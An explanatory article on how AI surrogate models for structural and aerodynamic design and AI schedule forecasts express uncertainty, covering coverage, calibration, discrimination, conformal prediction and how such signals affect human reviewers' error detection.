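# Communicating uncertainty in AI designs and schedules, and its effect on human error detection

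## What does it mean to communicate uncertainty, and to detect an error?

In AI-assisted engineering and planning, communicating uncertainty means indicating how far off a prediction may be, using a range, a probability, a coloured mark or a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". Engineers predict how a design will perform using surrogate models, which are fast learned models that approximate slow engineering simulations. Planners use models to forecast how long work will take or to draft the schedule. A person normally has to approve the result, and their job is to detect errors, which means challenging wrong outputs and accepting correct ones. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*, Nemani, Biggio and colleagues (2023) say that a clear advantage of uncertainty information is that users learn when to trust a prediction and when to take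 extra care. This claim is about both people and models, so testing it requires separate measures for each.

A reviewer at a construction firm might receive two AI outputs. One model has chosen the beams and columns of a steel frame and predicts that the roof will sway 42 mm in the design wind, against a limit of 50 mm. Another forecasts that the frame will be finished on 14 March. Both look settled. Suppose the outputs were instead given as ranges, each marked 90%: 35 to 54 mm, and 3 March to 18 April. The sway limit falls inside the first range, and the end of the crane hire, on 31 March, falls inside the second. The reviewer would then have good reason to ask questions that the single numbers did not prompt. She still would not know whether this particular frame contains a mistake, because the whole sway range would be in the wrong place if the model had used the wrong wind load.

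### Ranges and coverage

Such a range is a prediction interval, meant to contain the true value with a stated probability. Nemani and colleagues give the example of a bearing with a predicted remaining life of 120 ± 15 weeks at 95%, though they call it a confidence interval, as many engineers do. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value, and checking it requires many forecasts with known outcomes. A set of 90% intervals should miss about one outcome in ten, so a single finish date outside its range doesn't prove that the forecast was faulty.

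Coverage is also an average. Methods that adjust intervals to reach a target generally aim for what *CLEAR* (2025), a paper on building such intervals, calls marginal coverage, which means the intervals contain the true value for a certain percentage of the data on average. Suppose a model's 90% intervals contain the true sway for 78 of 80 low-rise frames and 12 of 20 tall ones. Overall coverage is 90%, but coverage for the tall frames is only 60%, so the 90% label badly misleads a reviewer checking a tall frame.

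Good coverage also doesn't make an interval useful. A forecaster could achieve exactly 90% coverage by giving nine jobs in ten a range from tomorrow to the next century and the tenth a range that ended last year. *Uncertainty Characteristics Curves* (2021), which proposes a way to compare intervals, makes the same point that a poor interval can have a perfect calibration curve. Usefulness also depends on the interval's width, and above all on whether that width changes from case to case with the actual risk of error.

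### Two kinds of uncertainty

Part of the width comes from variability in the outcome itself, which is called aleatoric uncertainty (engineers often write "aleatory"). For example, steel varies from one specimen to the next, fabrication has tolerances, and wind loads differ from year to year. The rest is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned because it had little training data, lacked a relevant input or had an unsuitable form.

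One standard calculation splits the total variance of a prediction into the average noise variance across the plausible models and the variance among those models' central predictions. Suppose several schedule models fit the same past jobs equally well. Each predicts random delays with a standard deviation of 3 days, and their central predictions have a standard deviation of 4 days. The variances, 9 and 16, add up to 25, so the planner sees a range based on a standard deviation of 5 days.

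It would help her to know which part of the uncertainty is larger, because she can only leave a buffer against random delay, but if the model is unreliable for this case, she can get a second estimate or run the full simulation. Nemani and colleagues note that epistemic uncertainty is typically high in the cases where a model fails, but that commercial tools often output only the total uncertainty.

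The line between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is less firm than the names suggest. The usual definition of epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data would remove, but Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this definition conflicts with the usual way of measuring it. In Young's counterexample, every training case comes from condition A, where outcomes are coin flips, but the question is about condition B, where a hidden fact determines the outcome. No amount of further data from A helps, but a single observation from B removes the uncertainty entirely. Similarly, if engineers train a model on low-rise frames and then use it on a tower, another thousand low-rise frames might not improve its predictions for the tower. The split also depends on the choice of model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that a richer model can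 sometimes explain what another model treats as irreducible noise. For example, rain delays are noise to a schedule model with no weather input.

### Calibration and discrimination

Many AI outputs carry a single confidence figure instead of a range, such as 80% confidence that a beam is adequate. Calibration is how closely these figures match how often the outputs are right. If they are well calibrated, claims made at 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well the figures separate right outputs from wrong ones. A reviewer looking for errors needs discrimination, and most of the confusion in this subject comes from treating calibration as a substitute for it.

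A common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts outputs into bins by confidence and averages the gap between each bin's mean confidence and its share of correct outputs, weighted by bin size. A perfect score is 0. A common measure of how well confidence separates correct outputs from wrong ones is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly drawn correct output has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet on which of the two outputs is correct. Someone who bets on the more confident output wins half the time at 0.5 and every time at 1.

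A model that is right 80% of the time and assigns 80% confidence to every output has a calibration error of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because right and wrong outputs get the same score. Someone reviewing 100 of its outputs would know to expect about 20 errors, but not where they are. Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) mention this case in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* as a reason to report both measures.

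Another model with the same overall accuracy might assign 95% confidence to 80 of its outputs, of which 76 are right, and 20% to the remaining 20, of which 4 are right. Calibration error is again zero, but AUROC is now 0.875, and a reviewer who rechecks only the 20 doubtful outputs will be looking at 16 of the 20 errors. Relabeling the two confidence levels as 99% and 90% preserves the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, but raises the calibration error to about 0.17. Anyone who takes the 90% at face value will then accept the bad outputs. Calibration therefore matters because it makes a confidence score interpretable, but it cannot add information that the score lacks.

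Real models show milder versions of this. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), two ways of training a language model to state its confidence reached similarly low calibration error in most cases. With few labelled examples, however, one had a worse AUROC, apparently because its confidence stayed close to the model's average accuracy. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) measured the confidence of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as it picked puzzle pieces from a person's description. The raw probabilities averaged 0.97, but only 53% of the placements were right. Rescaling the probabilities cut the calibration error from 0.44 to 0.16 but did not improve AUROC, which went from 0.64 to 0.62. Srey and colleagues give the general reason, which is that if a score holds no information about correctness, remapping that score alone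 will not produce strong discrimination.

Calibration error has the same weakness as coverage: it averages over groups. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that make classification-type decisions, found that one model had a calibration error of 0.045 on Portuguese requests overall but 0.312 on those about dates and times. Small groups inflate the measure somewhat, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

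Discrimination can matter more than the model's accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) derives conditions under which people make better decisions with the less accurate of two AIs because its confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones. The result is mathematical and assumes that people make good use of the confidence they see, which has to be tested empirically.

### Catching errors

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that reliable error detection is crucial to effective human oversight, and propose analysing it with signal detection theory. Psychologists developed the theory to study judgments based on noisy evidence. It distinguishes between how well a person can tell two things apart and how readily they report one of them.

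Measuring how well a reviewer detects errors in AI outputs starts from two proportions. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer challenges, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer challenges. Both rates require a definition of "wrong". For a continuous prediction such as sway, the definition can be a tolerance or a rule such as "on the wrong side of the limit". For a schedule, it must carefully distinguish a bad forecast from a reasonable one that missed because of bad luck. Experimenters usually avoid this difficulty by using cases with known answers.

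The theory then supposes that every output arouses some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, because some correct designs look odd and some bad ones look fine. She objects whenever suspicion passes her threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in units of their spread:

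d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 20% becomes −0.84 and 70% becomes 0.52. A reviewer who challenges right and wrong outputs at the same rate has a d′ of zero, whatever that rate is. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models deciding when to act, gives the usual estimate of the threshold, c, which is minus one half of the sum of the same two z values. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to object.

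In a hypothetical example, an AI produces 100 outputs, 20 of which are wrong. The same reviewer sees them in three versions: with no sign of uncertainty, with a general hedge on every output, and with flags mostly on the wrong outputs.

| Version | Wrong outputs challenged (of 20) | Correct outputs challenged (of 80) | Catch rate | False rejection rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 10 | 16 | 70% less 20 points, i.e. 50% | 20% | 0.84 | 0.42 |
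| General hedging | 14 | 30 | 70% | 37.5% | 0.84 | −0.10 |
| Well-placed flags | 14 | 16 | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |

With general hedging she catches four more errors, and anyone who counted only caught errors would call it a success. She also challenges 14 more correct outputs. Her d′ has not moved. The hedge has lowered her threshold, and an instruction to be stricter could have had the same effect with no uncertainty information at all. With well-placed flags she catches the same 14 errors and disturbs no more correct outputs than she did at the start, so d′ rises to about 1.37. (Her c shifts as well, because the formula measures the threshold from the midpoint between the two groups, and the wrong outputs now stand further out.)

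A lower threshold can still be worth having. If a missed error could bring down a frame and a needless query takes an hour, it is well worth making 14 extra queries to catch four more errors. It may not be in a planning office that rechecks hundreds of task durations a week, where reviewers who keep finding nothing wrong may stop looking. The right threshold depends on the harm from missed errors and the burden of needless queries, but a higher d′ is better at any threshold.

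One limit of the measure is that it assumes suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for right and wrong outputs. It also has no finite value when a reviewer catches every error or never objects to a correct output, so analysts adjust the rate slightly in those cases. When there are few errors, a single catch can change d′ noticeably. In the baseline row, catching 11 errors instead of 10 would raise it from 0.84 to 0.97.

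### Trust, agreement and accuracy

Studies of people working with AI often measure something other than error detection. Trust ratings are the furthest from it, since a person can trust a system less across the board and be no better at finding its mistakes. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) note that explanations of AI outputs may raise trust ratings, while a synthesis of studies found no general gain in decision accuracy over the AI prediction alone. Ratings of how confident the AI sounds are no better a guide to error detection. In the human part of their puzzle study, Poelitz and colleagues had two groups read differently targeted hedges. The groups gave nearly the same confidence ratings, 58.5 and 56.6 out of 100, but one separated right placements from wrong ones far better than the other.

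Agreement rates measure how often the person accepts the AI's output. In the example, the reviewer accepts 70 of the 100 outputs with well-placed flags. A reviewer who challenged 30 outputs at random would also accept 70, but would on average catch 6 errors and reject 24 correct outputs, for a d′ of zero. Agreement also includes cases where the person would have reached the same answer alone. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) addresses both problems by counting only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed, and by scoring acceptance of correct and incorrect advice separately.

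Employers care most about final accuracy, the share of decisions that end up right, but it depends on more than detection. If every challenge leads to a perfect recheck, the reviewer finishes with 90 correct outputs at baseline and 94 with either general hedging or well-placed flags, even though hedging took 44 rechecks and the flags took 30. Scoring her verdicts directly is worse, because a colleague who approves everything unread would score 80, while she scores 74 at baseline, 64 with hedging and 78 with flags.

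The same problem occurs in real experiments. Marusich and colleagues asked people to classify individuals from short descriptions, sometimes showing them an AI prediction and its uncertainty, and measured their accuracy and how well their confidence matched it. In the task based on census records, the AI was right in about 88% of cases. A participant who copied every prediction would have been about 88% accurate and caught none of the AI's errors.

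## How is uncertainty attached to an AI design prediction?

To build a surrogate model, engineers run a simulation, such as a finite-element analysis, on hundreds or thousands of designs, then fit a model that predicts the results from a design's description. The surrogate takes milliseconds to predict a single number for a new design. To turn that number into a range, engineers need an estimate of how far off it may be. Gaussian processes, deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout derive this estimate mainly from how tightly the training data constrain the prediction. Split conformal prediction derives it from the model's errors on designs outside its training set.

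### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process assumes that similar designs behave similarly. A function called the kernel sets the correlation between the results for any two designs. This correlation is close to 1 when the designs are nearly identical and falls towards 0 as they become less similar. Given the results for some simulated designs, these correlations determine a best prediction for a new design and a standard deviation around it.

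The arithmetic is easiest with one simulated frame. Suppose that sway in a family of steel frames averages 40 mm with a standard deviation of 10 mm, and that the simulated frame sways 44 mm. If the new frame's correlation with it is ρ, then:

predicted sway = 40 + ρ(44 − 40)

standard deviation = 10√(1 − ρ²)

For a very similar frame, with ρ = 0.95, the prediction is 43.8 mm with a standard deviation of 3.1 mm. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations each way, so it runs from about 38 to 50 mm. For a less similar frame, with ρ = 0.5, the prediction is 42 mm and the range is 25 to 59 mm. At ρ = 0, the simulation gives no information about the new frame, so the model predicts the family average.

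With many simulated designs, the variance becomes k(x,x) − kᵀK⁻¹k, where k(x,x) is the variance before any simulation, k lists the covariances between the new design and the simulated ones, and K holds the covariances among the simulated ones. The simulated sways don't appear in this formula, so once the kernel is fixed, the width depends on where the simulated designs lie and not on how well the model predicts there.

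The range widens with distance from known designs, as a reviewer would want, but how reliable its size is depends on the model's assumptions. *Conformal Approach To Gaussian Process Surrogate Evaluation With Coverage Guarantees* (2024) notes that the intervals rely on Gaussian behaviour and a well-specified prior, which are not always appropriate. *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation* (2026) calls some misspecification nearly certain in practical chemistry models.

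Gaussian processes also tend to struggle with large spatial outputs, such as the pressure over a whole car body. Deep networks may capture such outputs better, but many give no measure of uncertainty (Molnar, Laurence-Chasen and colleagues, 2024, *Uncertainty Visualization Challenges in Decision Systems with Ensemble Data & Surrogate Models*).

One solution is to put a Gaussian process on top of a neural network. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA did this for computer-aided engineering (CAE) in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*. Their model measures the distance between designs using features the network has learned, so the uncertainty range stays narrow if the network maps an unfamiliar car onto the features of familiar ones. They also added a second variance term, fitted to the errors that remain after training. They treat this term as the surrogate's misfit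 rather than physical randomness, because their simulations give the same result every time. In their car test, the distance-based standard deviation was only about 9.6% of the total standard deviation, so nearly all of the range's width came from the learned misfit.

### Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

A deep ensemble is several copies of the same network, each trained from a different random starting point. Engineers run a new design through all of them, take the mean as the prediction, and use the spread to set the range. Suppose five networks predict sways of 39, 41, 42, 43 and 45 mm. The mean is 42 mm and the standard deviation is 2.2 mm, so a 95% range would be about 38 to 46 mm.

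The reasoning is that independently trained networks will give different answers where the training data allow more than one. But the networks share their data and architecture, so they can also make the same error. If the simulation gives 49 mm, all five predictions are too low, and their spread would not have indicated the error.

Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread of predictions from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. It normally stops after training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on while engineers run the same design through the network many times. Each pass gives a slightly different answer. A variant called concrete dropout learns how often to switch off neurons in each layer, so engineers don't have to choose the rate by hand.

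The estimated spread becomes more stable as the number of dropout passes or networks increases. Tangsali and colleagues give an idealised formula for the relative error of an estimated standard deviation, 1/√(2(S − 1)) for S samples, which is about 35% for five networks, 16% for 20 dropout passes and 6% for 150. *Structure-Aware Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Neural Operator PDE Surrogates* (2026) used 10,000 dropout passes and concluded that adding more would barely change the band. A stable band can still be too narrow, however, and more passes would not correct that.

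Neither method measures distance from the training data. Tangsali and colleagues stress that the spread may not grow for an unfamiliar design, and that engineers have to test whether it does.

### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction works with any of these models, or with a surrogate that has no uncertainty estimate at all. Chin (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators*, sets out the standard procedure, which in the case of a frame would be:

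1. Keep n simulated frames out of training.
2. Predict the sway of each one and record the absolute error.
3. Sort the n errors from smallest to largest.
4. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest error as the half-width. The brackets mean rounding up.
5. For a new frame, report the prediction plus or minus that half-width.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, (n + 1)(1 − α) = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the half-width is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 9 mm, a predicted sway of 42 mm becomes a 90% range of 33 to 51 mm, which includes a limit of 50 mm.

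If the new frame is exchangeable with the 99 held-out ones, meaning that it could equally well have been any of the 100, its error is equally likely to take any rank among the 100 errors. The error lies within the half-width if it is among the 90 smallest, which has a probability of 90 in 100. This result doesn't require a bell curve or an accurate surrogate, but a poor surrogate gets a wide range.

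A 95% range needs a calibration set of at least 19 held-out designs, and with exactly 19 the half-width is the largest error among them. *Are you sure?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods for a type of equation-fitting, warns that intervals can become too wide to be practical with few samples. Coverage also depends on which designs happen to be in the calibration set. With 99 designs, the long-run coverage of a nominal 90% range varies with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so an engineer who calibrates once could easily end up with 87% or 93%.

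The guarantee is an average over designs like the held-out ones. *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation* confirms that conformal methods cannot guarantee coverage for each design without further assumptions. This matters especially for surrogates of deterministic programs, the setting of *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026). The simulated sway of a particular frame is a fixed number that the range either contains or misses, so the 90% refers to how often ranges contain the simulated sway across randomly drawn frames.

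The basic version also gives every design the same interval width. *Surrogate Assisted Pedestrian Protection Design via a Foundation Model Orchestrated Workflow* (2026) reports one 95% interval for each predicted metric, so that designers can pick out candidates near a safety threshold for full simulation. That is useful, but a constant width does not distinguish good predictions from bad ones.

To get widths that vary, engineers divide each held-out error by the model's spread for that design, sort the ratios, and multiply the chosen ratio by the new design's spread. If the 90th smallest ratio is 3, a frame with a spread of 2 mm gets ±6 mm and one with a spread of 5 mm gets ±15 mm. This method still guarantees average coverage, but the ranges are wider for bad predictions only if the model's original spread was also larger for them.

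Moving to a new kind of design, which is ordinary in design work, breaks the assumption behind the coverage guarantee. *Multi-Granularity Conformal Prediction for Reliable Neural-Operator Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026) cautions that coverage may no longer hold for a vehicle far from the training and calibration data, and that its intervals then serve only as screening indicators.

The other is optimisation. Lipaei, Ghaemi and Sabzikari (2025), in *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design*, point out that an optimiser tends towards regions where the surrogate's errors are favourable. Suppose it searches 10,000 frames for the lightest one with a predicted sway below 50 mm. A frame whose sway the surrogate underestimates can be lighter and still meet that limit, so the selected frame is more likely than a random one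 to have an underestimated sway. The 90% figure applied to frames drawn at random, so it doesn't apply to the selected frame.

### Arup's steel-frame surrogate

The engineering firm Arup made an early attempt to show such ranges to structural engineers. In *Uncertainty-Aware Surrogates for Early Stage Design Prototyping*, Luxton, Weerasinghe and Kannan (2023) built a surrogate that predicts the natural frequencies of steel frames, the rates at which a frame vibrates when disturbed. Six numbers describe each frame, namely the number of bays and the length of the members in each of three directions. The team simulated 1,978 frames in Arup's finite-element program and recorded the first six frequencies of each.

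They trained a small network on 929 frames with three to ten bays in each direction, validated it on another 104, and tested it on 863 frames from outside the training range, some with far more bays. For each prediction, they ran 150 stochastic passes, because they had found that 100 to 200 were enough for a stable answer, and took the shortest interval that held 95% of the probability. They tried both Monte Carlo dropout and a method that adds noise to the network's weights during training and saves 150 versions of the network.

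An engineer moves sliders to change the frame, and a 3D modelling program redraws it. The surrogate makes its prediction in under 40 milliseconds, at least 100 times faster than the simulation. The program then colours the frame on a scale from green to red, with red for the least certain predictions. The colour depends on the width of the interval divided by the predicted frequency.

Because the colour depends on the interval's width relative to the prediction, a flexible frame looks less certain than a stiff one with the same absolute uncertainty. For example, an interval 0.5 Hz wide is 5% of a 10 Hz prediction but 25% of a 2 Hz prediction. The colour also doesn't show whether the frame meets its vibration limit, so a solid green frame can still fail.

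Both methods gave wider intervals outside the training range, and the intervals widened as the error grew, faster with dropout than with the other method. This is encouraging evidence that interval width can help distinguish less accurate predictions from more accurate ones. However, Luxton and colleagues plotted error against width and didn't report coverage, so it's unknown whether the 95% intervals contained close to 95% of the simulated frequencies. Their results don't establish any accuracy guarantee, although they write that a threshold on the uncertainty would let practitioners use the surrogate "without losing accuracy guarantees on unseen data".

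The evaluation didn't include engineers' judgments either. The paper acknowledges that most engineers are unfamiliar with probabilistic machine learning and offers the traffic-light colouring as a way around this, but it left open whether the colours would help anyone find a bad prediction.

### What coverage do learned surrogates achieve?

Studies from 2025 and 2026 that measured coverage usually found the uncorrected ranges from ensembles and dropout far too narrow. Tangsali and colleagues trained surrogates on 3,252 fastback cars to predict pressure and friction over the body surface, then tested them on 100 unseen fastbacks. Ranges meant to contain 95% of the simulated values contained 90.0% with the Gaussian process, 68.1% with an ensemble of five, and 51.1% with dropout.

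Coverage falls further when several outputs must all be covered together. Lipaei and colleagues trained an ensemble using a database of 150,000 glider wing simulations and used 14 of its outputs to choose designs. Even if each output had 95% coverage and misses were independent, all 14 would be covered only 49% of the time. The raw ensemble's joint coverage was 17.5%. Calibrating each output separately raised it to 58.3%. The team then applied the conformal procedure to the largest of the 14 scaled errors for each design, which raised joint coverage to 94.7%.

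One study appears to support dropout. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, Chavare (2026) compared concrete dropout with an ensemble of ten networks for predicting how a car's bumper beam crushes. Ranges of two standard deviations each way should contain about 95% of the simulated results. They contained 100% with dropout and 42.2% with the ensemble, although the ensemble's predictions were more accurate. On two of the test runs, nine of the ten networks agreed almost perfectly and shared a bias, so their range of 2 to 4 mm missed the simulated displacement about 95% of the time.

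The ensemble's failure clearly demonstrates shared error, but the evidence for dropout is limited because Chavare tested five runs and tracked one point on the beam. Tangsali and colleagues used the same kind of dropout in a closely related network on a full-vehicle crash, where its ranges had 46.4% coverage at the points inside the cabin that engineers monitor. Engineers can't assume that a method that gave cautious ranges on one component will do so on another.

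Adjusting the uncertainty estimates using held-out designs corrects most of this miscalibration. Tangsali and colleagues used a simpler method than the conformal one, multiplying each standard deviation by a constant fitted to held-out errors. On car designs, the constants were 1.19 to 1.40 for the Gaussian process, 2.61 to 3.44 for the ensemble and 3.62 to 5.01 for dropout.

| Study and problem | Method | Target | Uncorrected | Corrected, familiar designs | Corrected, unfamiliar designs |
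|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangsali and colleagues, car surfaces | Gaussian process | 95% | 90.0% | 94.9% | 91.1–92.7% |
| Same | Ensemble of 5 | 95% | 68.1% | 95.4% | 94.7% |
| Same | Dropout | 95% | 51.1% | 94.8% | 92.9–93.3% |
| Same team, crash displacement in cabin | Gaussian process | 95% | 83.1% | 93.3% | Not tested |
| Same | Dropout | 95% | 46.4% | 98.1% | Not tested |
| Chavare, bumper beam | Ensemble of 10 | About 95% | 42.2% | Not tested | Not tested |
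| Same | Dropout | About 95% | 100% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Lipaei and colleagues, 14 glider outputs jointly | Ensemble of 5 | 95% | 17.5% | 94.7% | 73.8% |

Chin's conformal ranges for a heat-conduction problem contained the right answer 89.1% of the time against a target of 90%, a gap small enough to be chance. Some published percentages resemble this coverage rate but measure something else. *A Bayesian latent Gaussian process framework for aerodynamic uncertainty quantification* (2026) reports that between 94.2% and 95.8% of its predictive samples fell inside the released 95% truth intervals. That is a comparison of two distributions at four test conditions, not a count of how often a predicted range contained the right answer.

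### Failure outside the training range

The results in the table's last column depend heavily on what counted as "unfamiliar". For the cars, it meant a different rear end, either a notchback or an estate, and coverage fell by at most about four points. The glider team deliberately chose extreme wings and flight conditions, and joint coverage fell from 94.7% to 73.8%.

Tangsali and colleagues found a much larger failure with airfoils. They trained their models on angles of attack (the angle between the wing section and the oncoming air) from about −2.5° to 12.5°, corrected the uncertainty ranges on held-out cases within those limits, and then tested up to 2.5° beyond either end. Typical errors should have been about equal to the stated standard deviations, but they were 4.7 times as large with the Gaussian process and twice as large with dropout. The ratio was smaller for dropout partly because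 its predictions were already poor within the training range and had less room to get worse.

The ensemble's spread increased in unfamiliar regions, but too little. Its pressure error was 35% higher on estate cars than on fastbacks, while its standard deviation was only 11% higher. Multiplying the spread by a constant cannot fix this, because it widens the ranges for familiar and unfamiliar cars by the same proportion.

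The width of the uncertainty range is also not a reliable sign that a design is unfamiliar. Tangsali and colleagues tested whether a car's average uncertainty could separate new body styles from fastbacks. For notchbacks, the AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.56, which is about chance level. For estates, whose shape differs more, it was 0.65 to 0.88, depending on the method.

Measuring distance directly is more promising. Lipaei and colleagues calculated each wing's average distance to its 20 nearest training examples and calibrated separately for near and distant wings. Coverage on the extreme designs rose from 73.8% to 91.1%, but the ranges became 55% wider. For the actual design search, they kept the ordinary conformal ranges and barred the optimiser from distant wings. After settling on 20 wings, they simulated each at three speeds. The ranges contained the simulated result in 58 of the 60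 new simulations. This is good evidence that the safeguards worked in this search, though the three simulations of each wing aren't independent tests.

### Does a wide range mean a bad prediction?

Within a single car, the ranges did tend to be widest where the predictions were worst. Tangsali and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.73 between the uncertainty and the error at each point on the surface. A map of the uncertainty would therefore show an engineer roughly where the errors are largest, such as at the trailing edge of the roof.

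The results were weaker for whole designs. Ranking cars by uncertainty to decide which to simulate in full had a modest benefit. In the crash study, the surrogates badly predicted how two of the seven test designs rebounded. The Gaussian process's errors on these two were 3.5 times those on the other five, yet its ranges were no wider. The dropout ranges were narrower, at 0.83 times the width after correction, although the errors were 1.8 times as large. Both designs lay inside the range of component thicknesses that the team had sampled, so a check on distance might well have passed them too. Seven designs are a small sample, but these are the errors a reviewer would most want to find, and the overall coverage of 93% and 98% did not reveal them.

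Engineers also tend to judge a design by one summary figure, such as drag, and calculating its uncertainty takes further care. Drag is a sum over the whole surface, and errors at neighbouring points tend to be too high or too low together, so they don't largely cancel in the sum as independent errors would. Tangsali and colleagues preserved these shared errors by calculating drag separately for each network in the ensemble. The resulting standard deviation was 15 to 22 times what the independence assumption gave. This larger figure still wasn't shown to identify the cars with the worst drag predictions, and the relationship between drag uncertainty and drag error was too inconsistent even to rank the methods.

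### What the interval leaves out

In all of these coverage measurements, the "true value" is the output of the reference simulation. A range with perfect coverage contains the result the simulation would have given, which can differ from how the finished structure will behave.

A wrong load is the simplest case. Suppose the surrogate accurately predicts 42 mm of sway for the wind load that someone entered, but the correct load for the site is 25% higher. If the frame responds in proportion to load, the sway will be 52.5 mm, which is over the 50 mm limit. Both loads may be well inside the range of the training data, in which case the uncertainty range around the prediction is no wider for the wrong load than for the correct one.

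Boundary conditions, which describe how a structure is held in place, can matter even more. In a single-storey frame with very stiff beams, changing the column bases from fixed to pinned cuts the sideways stiffness to a quarter, so 42 mm of sway becomes 168 mm. The six inputs to Arup's surrogate were all geometric, and Luxton and colleagues assumed the boundary conditions and materials when they generated the data. The surrogate would therefore give two frames with the same geometry but different column bases the same prediction, interval and shade of green.

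The interval covers only the outputs that someone chose to predict, and therefore cannot show that a requirement is missing. Arup's surrogate predicts frequencies, so its colours do not show whether the frame is strong enough. Similarly, a glider wing could satisfy every constraint in the search and still be too long for its trailer.

Errors in the reference simulation pass into the surrogate. Lipaei and colleagues used a fast method that assumes smooth, attached, incompressible flow. They describe it as low-fidelity compared with programs that model the air's viscosity, and intend it for early screening. Their 58 successes out of 60 were measured against further runs of the same program, so they wouldn't expose an error shared by all the runs.

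Engineers can add some of the missing uncertainty. Pillai, Burnell and colleagues list variation in materials, environmental conditions and assembly quality in *Effects of Robust Convex Optimization on Early-Stage Design Space Exploratory Behavior*. A surrogate's interval includes these sources only if someone adds them. Because a surrogate is fast, engineers can run it thousands of times with different plausible loads. If the surrogate's own standard deviation is 5 mm and a 10% variation in load contributes 4.2 mm, the combined standard deviation is √(5² + 4.2²), or about 6.5 mm.

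It is unclear how many engineers would do this. Pillai and colleagues interviewed five users of an aerospace design tool, who said that at the concept stage they either applied a standard 20% margin to uncertain quantities or made no allowance. Most thought they ought to account for uncertainty but felt little pressure to. A spread of plausible loads also covers only ordinary variation around the load in the file, so if that load belonged to another site, the spread would be centred on the wrong value.

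## How is uncertainty attached to an AI schedule forecast?

Software can forecast a project's finish date by simulating its planned tasks or by training a model on how long past projects took. The simulation runs the whole project thousands of times, each time picking a duration for each task from a range of possible durations. Either method can give a range of finish dates, but that range reflects only the kinds of delay that the task estimates or the past projects include.

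### Activity networks and three-point estimates

A schedule is a network of activities, some of which can't start until others finish. Suppose a contractor needs 15 working days to cast the foundations of a steel frame and 20 to fabricate the steel, and can do both at once. Erecting the frame takes another 10 days and can start only when both are done. Roofing then takes 8. The path through the foundations takes 33 days and the path through fabrication takes 38, so the project takes 38 days. In general, the project lasts as long as its longest path:

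T = max over all paths of (sum of the durations on the path)

Planners call the longest path the critical path, because a delay to any activity on it delays the finish. The foundations can run five days late without delaying the finish, but if they run seven days late, their path becomes critical and the finish slips by two days.

The traditional critical path method gives each activity one fixed duration. In *Bayesian Probabilistic Schedule Updating for Construction Digital Twins*, Khoshkonesh, Mohammadagha and colleagues (2026) criticise the method because it treats only one path as critical and so misses the risk from near-critical paths, such as the one through the foundations.

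A three-point estimate replaces the fixed duration with an optimistic value a, a most likely value m and a pessimistic value b. PERT (Program Evaluation and Review Technique), a long-established planning method, converts them as follows:

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

standard deviation = (b − a) / 6

For an activity estimated at 8, 10 and 18 days, the mean is 66/6 = 11 days and the standard deviation is 10/6, or about 1.7 days. The mean is a day longer than the most likely duration because the longest estimate is 8 days above that duration and the shortest is only 2 days below it.

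When activities follow one another, their mean durations add. Their variances also add if their delays are independent. Four such activities in a row have a mean of 44 days and a standard deviation of 3.3 days. A planner who added the most likely durations would promise 40 days, but the chance of finishing by then is about 12% if the total duration follows a bell curve.

PERT applies this sum to the critical path alone. *Resource-Based Time and Cost Prediction in Project Networks* (Mirjalili, Barghi and Shadrokh Sikari, 2025) explains that this method fails when several paths are nearly critical or when activities share resources. Simulating the whole network accounts for the near-critical paths.

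### Monte Carlo simulation

A Monte Carlo schedule simulation has four steps:

1. Draw a random duration for every activity from its distribution.
2. Find the longest path with those durations and record the finish date.
3. Repeat many times. Khoshkonesh and colleagues use 10,000 runs.
4. Sort the recorded dates.

The project finishes by the P50 date in half the runs and by the P80 date in 80% of them. When 10,000 runs are sorted by finish date, these are the 5,000th and 8,000th dates. For the four activities in a row, P50 is about 44 days and P80 about 47. The planner can also count how many runs miss the contract date and how often each activity falls on the longest path.

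A P80 date is a one-sided limit. If P80 dates are well calibrated, 80% of projects finish on or before their P80 dates, and one in five finishes later. An 80% prediction interval has two limits, normally P10 and P90.

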